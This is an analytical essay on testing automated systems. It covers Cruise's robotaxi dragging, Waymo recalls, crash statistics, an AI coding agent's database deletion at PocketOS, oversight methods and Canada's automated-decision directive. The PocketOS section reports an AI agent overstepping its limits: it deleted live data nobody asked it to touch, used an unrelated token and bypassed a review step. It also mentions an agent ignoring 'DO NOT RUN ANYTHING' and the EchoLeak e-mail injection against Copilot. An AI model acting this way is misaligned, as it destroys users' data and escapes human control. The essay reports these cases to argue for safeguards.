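Software can react faster than a person. If the taxi had braked as soon as the Nissan struck the woman, it would have had about two seconds to spare by Exponent's braking figures, although Exponent thought that even this might not have prevented the collision. The taxi had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, but its planning software checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, not whether they might hit each other. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) is more critical than Exponent and argues that the taxi had several ways to avoid the first impact.

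The Nissan's driver, who fled, started the accident, but the taxi caused the dragging. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without checking.

### How a safety rule caused harm

After a collision, Cruise's software chose whether to stay put or pull over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). Pulling over is often sensible, because another vehicle may hit a car stopped in a busy lane. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that exposes people to as little danger as possible. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging to the pullover manoeuvre, which went wrong because the taxi did not detect the woman underneath it.

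Two errors led the software to pull over. First, it got her position wrong. Just before the impact, the taxi's lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the taxi and recorded a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop if it had recorded a frontal collision.

The second error was in the taxi's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The taxi had stopped in that lane, which was an acceptable place to end the manoeuvre, but the mislabelling caused the software to look for somewhere else to stop. Without the map error, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was despite getting her position wrong.

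A camera on the taxi's left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. Like Knight's router, the taxi had no kill switch designed for the error it was making. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block in search of a place to stop.

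A better rule would have reflected how much worse it is to drag a person than to block a lane while someone checks the car. If dragging a person were 1,000 times as bad, pulling over would be justified only if the chance that someone was underneath were below about one in 1,000. Software that has lost track of something the car just hit can hardly establish that the chance is so low. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the taxi could have waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move.

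### What simulation can miss

It is unclear which collisions Cruise had simulated before the accident. The recall report mentions only simulations that Cruise ran afterwards, and Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted. Cruise used these extensive simulations and a search of its driving records to identify the circumstances in which the same fault could recur. This took about three weeks, partly because such circumstances are rare.

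Developers cannot simulate every possible crash. If they describe a crash by ten features, such as the pedestrian's posture and the speed of the nearest car, and allow five values for each, there are almost 10 million combinations. They have to choose a sample to test, and few people would think to include a pedestrian thrown into the car's path by another vehicle.

Simulators can also miss errors that begin with the sensors. Some save computing time by giving the driving software the exact position of every object. Such a test could not have reproduced Cruise's error, which began when the lidar detected little more than one of the pedestrian's legs.

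Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing how the car responds to a situation separately from what caused it. On a closed course, they could place a dummy against or under the car in many positions and check that the car never moves. They wouldn't need to foresee how a person might end up there. They could also repeat the test with deliberate errors in the map. This resembles starting a driving policy on the roadside verge to see whether it can recover from a mistake.

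### The recall and the missing three weeks

On the afternoon after the accident, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that this was not justified, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Cruise could have taken the narrower precaution of making every car stay put after any collision, but it kept the fleet running with the fault.

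By then, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff met several regulators that day and played them a video of the accident, but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging in the video. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead them. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

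California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's omission, which it said had made it harder to judge the cars' safety in time. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere. If staff had explained the dragging on 3 October, regulators could have acted up to three weeks earlier. Vogt later resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

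The recall in November covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise changed the part that detects collisions, and reported that a car with the update would have stayed still in the 2 October accident. Any acceptable fix has to handle that crash, but it can still fail in a slightly different one.

### How many miles are enough?

The accident was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. A simple calculation shows that this record could prove little about the cars' safety.

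Suppose an event has the same small chance p of happening on every mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving n miles without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A fleet that drives five million miles without injuring a pedestrian could still have a true rate as high as one injury every 1.7 million miles. After one injury in five million miles, the plausible rate is between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. Vogt could not have known from the mileage alone whether the accident was extremely rare.

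Testing how often a car causes deaths takes far more miles because deaths are rarer. In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, according to RAND, a US research institute. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. According to RAND's report, quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

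A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet ten times safer would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing. After one death, a fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Showing that a fleet is safer than people takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take five billion miles of driving. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. Chance could easily shift either total by six or seven, so a much shorter test could not reliably detect the difference. The paper criticises the statistical method behind RAND's figure and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo as inaccurate when crashes are few.

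### Updates and shared faults

These calculations assume that the fleet's software stays the same, but developers keep updating it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has reported driving over four million miles a week. If it released a new version every month, each would cover about 17 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the US rate. Most of the software stays the same between versions, so miles driven on older versions still provide some evidence about the new one's safety. How much depends on what has changed, and a small change to a rule such as Cruise's can have serious effects.

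The cars in a fleet also share the same faults. Human drivers make many of the same mistakes, but rarely all at once. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in 2026 because they might drive into flooded roads, and an estimated 100% of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

A shared fault can stay hidden for a long time and then affect every car. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars averages one breakdown a year. If the cars break down independently, a three-year test has a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If all 1,000 break down together once in 1,000 years, perhaps during an unusual power cut, the average is the same, but the test has only a 0.3% chance of revealing the fault.

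Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because a fix can reach every car quickly. Waymo's first flooding incident was on 20 April, and all 3,791 affected cars had an interim update that same day.

### What developers do besides counting miles

No developer can drive hundreds of millions of miles before every release, so developers combine several kinds of evidence. In simulation, they can run each new version through every past incident and thousands of variations. Closed courses allow far fewer tests but use real sensors, brakes and road surfaces.

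In real traffic, a safety driver can take over when the car makes a mistake. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* lists having one among the precautions that could have prevented the dragging. But when the driver brakes, developers have to simulate what the software would have done next, which makes the car's record harder to interpret. The driver may also lose concentration after many uneventful hours.

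Another precaution is to limit where and when the cars drive, for example to streets the company has mapped in detail. This reduces the number of situations the cars can meet. But their performance on those streets is weak evidence of how they will handle faster roads or worse weather, so each expansion needs its own tests.

A safety case brings such evidence together. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For Cruise's post-crash rule, the main claim might have been that the car will not worsen anyone's injuries after a collision. It would have rested on three smaller claims:

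- The car detects every collision with a person.
- It knows where the person is afterwards.
- If it does not know, it stays still.

Evidence for the second claim would have been weak, because a car's exterior sensors have a poor view of what is underneath it. A careful reviewer would therefore have asked for strong evidence of the third, and found that the software did not work as claimed. The review is worthwhile only if someone tries to find such gaps. Knight Capital had also reviewed its own controls and concluded that they were adequate.

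Waymo makes a similar distinction. It describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check on performance and uses a separate methodology to judge whether its cars are ready for the road.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers on some measures. By the end of June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death.

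The second figure is based on very few crashes. The Waymo data to March 2026 cover about 220 million miles and include about three serious crashes, 47 fewer than the 50 expected from the human benchmark, which is a 94% reduction. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. At the US rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Waymo has only now driven roughly the distance that RAND calculated, using many versions of its software.

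The benchmark is open to question. It comes from Waymo's own analysis and, according to Waymo, represents human driving on surface streets (ordinary roads, not freeways). Quartz (2026) reports that the work has been peer-reviewed and includes a collaboration with the insurer Swiss Re, but that analysts consider the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads a limitation. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

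Raw crash counts can also make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. Without mileage, those figures mostly show that Waymo has the most cars on the road. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

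*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that a low average failure rate can also hide dangers in particular situations, including negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they had passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least five more violations after that, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

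### When the fix fails on the freeway

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. The company started carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026, after seven of its cars entered closed lanes in one day. In June it recalled 3,871 cars. By then there had been at least 13 such incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*.

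The Waymo cars' behaviour has a similar explanation to Cruise's pullover. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which attributes the behaviour partly to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The cars could enter an area where people were working on the road while avoiding another danger.

Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, and the next day a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway service throughout the US.

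On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It was still working on the freeway fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal regulators were also examining whether the school bus update had failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

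Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane incidents. The incidents would therefore not have worsened its injury statistics, even though the cars could easily have hit a road worker. Counting near misses and broken traffic rules can reveal this kind of fault before anyone gets hurt.

### The cost of waiting

Suspending a driverless service that is safer than human drivers also hurts people. When Waymo was driving just over four million miles a week, it estimated that its cars prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, stopping the service for four weeks would lead to three or four extra crashes in which someone is badly hurt or killed. Nobody could identify these victims or trace their injuries to the decision to stop.

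The estimate assumes that people would otherwise travel the same distance in ordinary cars with average drivers. The benefit would be smaller if many of them took a train instead. The estimate is also based on data from surface streets, so it does not measure the harm from a freeway ban.

The argument works only for a system that has already been shown to be safer than human drivers. Cruise's leaders relied on a similar argument when they kept their fleet running because of its overall record. But at the rate implied by Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had only about one serious-injury crash in Cruise's five million miles. Cruise therefore had far too little evidence to claim that its cars were safer, and it knew of a specific fault.

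California's response to Waymo was more limited than its suspension of Cruise. Waymo's driverless cars can still carry passengers on surface streets, where their record is strong. They cannot return to the state's freeways until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work. Until then, Waymo can keep testing there with a person behind the wheel.

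## PocketOS: an AI agent with access to live data

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database while trying to fix a minor fault. The agent was part of Cursor, a program for writing code, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. As with Cruise's taxi, the worst harm came from the response to an earlier problem.

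Nearly all the evidence comes from two interested parties. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, having already contacted lawyers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, responded on its blog with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on which command did the damage but disagree about which protections Railway already offered.

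### One command in nine seconds

According to Crane, the deletion happened like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so it looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give Railway commands. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
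4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume.
5. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume at once. The volume held the live database, and the backups stored with it disappeared too.

Crane says this took nine seconds. Even someone watching the screen would have had little chance to step in, and a kill switch that halted the agent after the command would not have saved any data.

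Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own AI agent, which holds every destructive step for a person to review. Cursor's agent bypassed Railway's agent and its review step by sending its command straight to the API, the interface that other programs use. Railway presumably learned little from testing its own agent about what an outside agent could do with a valid token.

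### Was the data lost?

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

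Some reports treated the loss as permanent. Skye Jacobs wrote in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) that the company had permanently lost the data from the three months since the old backup. Techzine reported that the recent data "could not be fully recovered". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* described the missing reservations but did not mention a recovery.

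But on Monday 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his post and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has "all their data".

The reports of lasting loss seem to rest on Crane's Saturday post, which he wrote before the recovery. No outsider appears to have checked the restored database. Still, Crane and Railway had been in open dispute two days earlier, and Crane would have had good reason to complain if much was missing. The incident most likely caused a weekend of serious disruption and little or no permanent loss. PocketOS presumably had to merge the recovered records with whatever its customers had entered in the meantime.

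### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as a written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to take details that came from the chatbot with "a grain of salt".

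That caution is justified because a language model answers by generating text that is likely to follow the conversation so far. Here the conversation presumably included the agent's instructions, the command and a question from an upset user. The model could write a convincing apology from these alone, whatever led to the deletion. Nothing guarantees that its explanation matches the computation that produced the command.

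The agent's reply also overstated how directly the deletion broke the rules. It quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code. The rule did not strictly cover the deletion, which went through Railway's API, but the deletion clearly went against the rule's purpose. Jacobs mistakenly attributed the agent's words to Crane.

The command itself is much better evidence, because both Crane and Railway published it. To find out why the agent sent it, researchers could recreate the situation in an isolated copy of the system and run it many times, changing one condition at a time, which would tell them more than asking the agent again. If the agent deleted the volume in 12 of 100 runs, but in only one of 100 when the volume's name included "production", that would be good evidence that an unclear name contributed.

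### What made a wrong guess so costly

The agent's mistake was to delete something without establishing what it was. Several other conditions turned that mistake into a crisis for PocketOS.

| Condition | On 24 April | What would have reduced the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Gave access to the whole Railway account and sat in a file the agent could read | A token with narrower rights, kept out of the agent's reach |
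| Confirmation | The API asked for none | Approval from a person, which the agent could not supply itself |
| Time to undo | None through the API, but 48 hours through Railway's website | The same 48 hours for both |
| Backups | Stored on the volume they were meant to protect | A recent copy stored elsewhere |

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now delays the deletion of backups. This is probably the most useful change, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting which deletion will be a mistake. A delay is a problem when someone needs to erase sensitive data immediately, but such requests can go through a separate procedure.

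Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited powers. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it, but its website did not make the choice obvious.

A token limited to staging presumably could not have deleted the live volume. But Crane needed his token to manage domains, and if those belonged to the live service, the token would still have had to work in production. In that case, he also needed to limit the kinds of action it allowed, so that it could change a domain but not delete a database.

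Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the customer's own backups only looked unavailable. If so, the data was safer than Crane could have known, but it took more than 30 hours to confirm that a backup existed, which was too late to help rental desks on Saturday morning. PocketOS could also have protected itself by keeping a recent copy with another company.

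A rough calculation shows why these conditions matter as much as the model. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something important once in 10,000 tasks, and a company gives it 100 tasks a day. That is about one wrong deletion every 100 days. With a model ten times as reliable, it is one every 1,000 days. If the company instead keeps the old model but adds a delay in which staff catch 95% of wrong deletions, one takes effect about every 2,000 days. With both changes, one takes effect about every 20,000 days, or 55 years.

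PocketOS lost its data and backups together because a single command deleted both. If two copies each had an independent 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing both would be 0.01%. The chances can be multiplied this way only if one mistake can't destroy both copies. If they were on the same volume, the chance of losing both could be close to 1%.

Written instructions to the agent are a weaker protection. Crane's project had explicit safety rules, and he concluded that such rules are only advice unless the systems around the agent enforce them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), similarly recommends giving an agent's tools only the permissions they need. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that Railway's official connection for AI tools makes it impossible for an agent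 to go rogue because it offers a fixed set of tools.

Confirmation works only if a person pays attention. At Citigroup, the trader could override a long list of warnings without reading them. A developer whose agent asks for approval 100 times a day may become just as careless, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that nobody can undo.

### Other incidents and the problem of counting them

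Crane's post lists earlier failures involving Cursor. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. It deleted files and shut down programs that were running. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to prevent the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane chose his examples to criticise Cursor, but the company's admission makes this one more credible than most. The fault was partly in the software meant to restrain the agent, so that software needs its own tests.

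Broad access can also help an attacker. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and e-mail. A specially written e-mail could make Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the vulnerability publicly and Microsoft patched it. Limiting what an assistant can read or send reduces the damage from both attacks and mistakes.

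Public collections of incidents are useful for finding such cases, but their entries vary in quality. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page summarizes the PocketOS case from press reports and says the deletion "reportedly" happened. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that refers to significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. But the 30 hours in Crane's account was how long he had waited for an answer from Railway, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup.

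These collections also cannot show how often agents fail, because they do not record how many tasks agents complete. The number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls, as with Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles. Combining collections can also count the same event twice, as it would with PocketOS.

Many failures never enter a collection of incidents. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered the API in April, Crane could have cancelled the deletion and would probably never have posted about it, even though the agent would have made the same mistake. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that agents have improved, that companies can undo more of their errors, or that fewer people report them.

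### Testing whole tasks more than once

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) includes a checklist for organisations that want to use agents. The checklist recommends running complete tasks in a staging environment as close as possible to the live one, and checking the agent's actions as well as its final answer. To check the actions, developers need a record of each run, called a trajectory, which contains the agent's reasoning, its commands and the results.

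The PocketOS case shows why tests should check more than an agent's final answer. If deleting a volume had made the credential error disappear, the agent could have reported the problem as fixed, and a test that looked only for the error would have passed it. A better test compares the databases, files and permissions before and after the run, and fails the agent if anything outside the task has changed.

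Such checks are still uncommon, although some benchmarks already check the state in which an agent leaves a system. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered matters such as security, speed or resilience. They also point out that there is no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. Their article offers recommendations and reports no experiment.

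One successful run is also weak evidence because an agent may act differently when given the same task again. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task, while the second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. If developers run each task eight times, the first agent will succeed all eight times on about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), and the second on 90%.

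A company can learn which tasks the second agent fails and give those tasks to a person. The first agent's failures are harder to avoid because any task may go wrong. Errors can also build up over long tasks, as they do for driving policies, so short tests may miss them.

### An experiment with shadow mode

If PocketOS had run the agent in shadow mode, developers could have seen the proposed deletion in the log while the database was still intact.

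In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested how much shadow mode adds to tests in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from live work. They used a simulated robot arm with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each skill they created six harmless updates and eight deliberately faulty ones, 42 in total. A faulty update might, for example, demand extra permissions or retry a failed movement too often.

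The first check compared each update's declared interface, permissions and behaviour with what the system expected. It blocked 18 of the 24 faulty updates and none of the 18 harmless ones. The sandbox then ran updates under controlled disturbances. In shadow mode, the old and new versions received the same inputs, but only the old version moved the arm.

The experiment on shadow mode counted these problems, as averages over five runs:

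| Problem | Found in the sandbox | Found only in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour near or beyond policy limits | 24 | 17 |
| Stalling until time ran out | 18 | Some, but no number given |
| Poorer recovery after a failure | 6 | 0 |
| Unstable retries | 0 | 8 |

Qin and colleagues report that shadow mode accounted for 40% of all detections, but the counts they list give 25 out of 73, or 34%. About seven extra stalls in shadow mode would explain the difference. Both figures are shares of detections, and one faulty update can cause several detections, so neither measures the share of faulty updates that the sandbox missed.

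The sandbox missed every case of unstable retries. Qin and colleagues attribute this to timing that appeared only with live inputs, but the "live" inputs in this experiment were also simulated. A sandbox with the same timing might have found these faults, so the result partly reflects how realistic the sandbox was. The researchers also planted the faults themselves, in categories their checks were designed to detect.

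They then compared the full procedure, including monitoring and rollback, with installing every update immediately. In the final round, 60% of the updates installed without checks led to unsafe behaviour, compared with none under the full procedure. The arm completed 72.9% of its tasks with unchecked updates, 67.4% with checked updates and 65.5% with no updates. The average improvement with checks was only about a quarter of that without them, although this difference could be due to chance.

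It is uncertain whether the result carries over to agents like Cursor's. Shadow mode is also harder to use with them, because an agent normally reads the result of each command before choosing the next. Since shadow mode doesn't carry out commands, developers must invent a result for the first one or stop the run. Shadow mode is therefore good at catching a single dangerous command, such as the one at PocketOS, but less useful for a fault that appears only 40 steps later.

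### Choosing how much human review an agent needs

A company can have a person review some of an agent's work instead of letting the agent work alone or not using it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, READY, for deciding how much of the work to review.

An oversight policy is a rule for when a person steps in, such as "send every answer with less than 80% stated confidence to an expert". Let R(π) be the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers together get right under oversight policy π, and C(π) the average cost, including the reviewers' time. If the company needs a reliability of at least Y, READY chooses

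π* = the policy with the lowest C(π) among those with R(π) ≥ Y

It makes this choice using a set of development cases. It then freezes the policy and tests it on held-out cases that played no part in the choice. The policy qualifies only if the held-out results statistically support the target.

The second step is needed because the first tends to select policies that did well by luck, as happens when a developer picks the best of many policies on one log. Testing on fresh cases removes this bias, but the result still needs a margin for chance. With 400 held-out cases, a score of 80% would support a claim of at least 76% accuracy at the usual 95% confidence level, but a score of 78% would not.

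Chatrath and colleagues tried the method with 16 agent systems on 750 cases of clinical audit, in which an agent checks old patient records against a medical standard. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and its confidence, and the oversight policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician.

| Model | Correct without review | Review needed to qualify at 76% |
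|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% of cases |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% of cases |

The two models were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Stated confidence helps reviewers only if it is lower when the agent is wrong, and equally accurate models can differ in this.

READY has therefore had a real trial, but on a task where the agent only reads records and writes a report, which a clinician can correct afterwards. At PocketOS, reviewing the agent's work after it had finished would have been too late, so the oversight policy would have had to require approval before the deletion.

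That is also harder to test. Developers can replay saved audit reports under many different confidence thresholds, but when a person interrupts an agent halfway, everything afterwards may change. Chatrath and colleagues note that developers must then run or simulate each policy. An agent can meet a target for average reliability and still cause a rare disaster, so READY allows a separate limit on severe losses.

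### Canary releases and rollback for agents

A canary release protects users less with an agent than with a website, because a single agent task can affect every user. If a company gives a new agent 1% of its tasks along with a token for the whole account, one of those tasks can still delete all the data.

The canary therefore has to limit permissions as well as the number of tasks. A company might first let the agent only read files, then edit copies of them, and then edit live records that staff can restore. Permission to delete anything permanently would come last, if at all. Each stage tests only the permissions it includes, so reading files without errors is weak evidence that an agent will delete the right ones.

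Some agents also change their own instructions, memory or tools, so the version a company tested may soon be out of date. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes that developers freeze the changed agent, test it on fresh cases, and then give it a limited canary release. The agent must clearly improve on at least one chosen goal and lose no more than a small set amount on any protected ability. It must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on its tools and network access, however well it scores.

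Lonkar measures losses against a fixed earlier version. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the one before, performance could fall by 20 points over 20 updates without any of them failing the check. But with Hoeffding's inequality, the statistical bound Lonkar's method relies on, developers would need about 15,000 fresh tests to rule out a loss of more than two points at 95% confidence, even if they observed no loss. Checking several abilities, or allowing for errors in the scoring, would take more tests.

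The procedure remains a framework. Lonkar ran a statistical simulation of it but states that nobody has validated it on a real agent.

Rollback has been tested more, with mixed results. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, it restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts after conditions changed. It failed in the rest even though a simulator can reset a robot arm instantly, which a real robot cannot do.

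Rolling back an agent to its previous version stops the new version from making further mistakes, but, as Lonkar points out, it cannot undo what the agent has already done in other systems. Restoring PocketOS's database required a surviving copy of the data. Before granting an agent a permission, a company should practise undoing the actions that permission allows, for example by deleting a test database and measuring how long recovery takes.

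### When a test reaches live systems

Jacobs wrote that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging. Both accounts can be true, because the agent was working on staging but could read a token that gave access to production. Running an agent that can reach live systems is a deployment, even if the developers regard it as a test.

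Developers of AI models face the same problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A safety rule that applied only once a model reached customers would have come too late to protect those organisations.

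Engineers therefore need to check the test environment before they run the agent in it. They can search it for real passwords and tokens, and replace them with ones that work nowhere else. They can then send a harmless request from inside the environment to a live system and confirm that it fails. They should repeat both checks after every change, since a new file can contain a working token. Knight Capital's 2011 accident with leftover test data shows that ordinary software needs similar precautions.

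A sealed environment is safer but less realistic, because it has to replace outside services with imitations that may not return the same errors or delays. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an obviously artificial environment is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave with live data.

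## Canada's directive: testing required before use

PocketOS could decide how thoroughly to test its agent, but Canadian federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. The directive comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets rules for running the government. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people or businesses, it must assess the risks, test the software and publish information about it.

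The Treasury Board last amended the directive on 24 June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

### Which systems it covers

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's guide to its scope. It applies to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones they have significantly modified. It does not cover the armed forces or the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects tax and also pays some benefits.

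A pilot counts as full use if its results affect real clients, but a test that affects nobody does not. Before meeting the requirements, a department can therefore probably run a silent trial, where the system's results are not used, but not a canary release, where they are used for a small group of clients.

The directive also excludes software that only performs a calculation or applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age. Officials could have described Robodebt's averaging as simple arithmetic. The averaging should fall under a directive like Canada's, because it replaced a judgement about what someone had earned each fortnight, but somebody would have to recognise that before any duty to test applied.

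### How the assessment sets the level

Departments work out a system's impact level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce them, worth up to 77. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, then

final score = R if M is below 80% of its maximum, or 0.85 × R otherwise

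The level depends on the final score as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a winter heating allowance. The software estimates each applicant's income from past records and refuses anyone whose predicted income is above a limit. The maximum scores below are real, but the points are invented.

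| Area | Answers that raise the score | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Applicants include seniors and people with disabilities | 12 | 22 |
| System | An outside company built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | It learns from new cases and is hard to explain | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | It decides who receives a benefit | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | A wrong refusal can leave someone without heating | 27 | 52 |
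| Data | It uses personal information from several sources | 30 | 55 |
| Total | | 92 | 169 |

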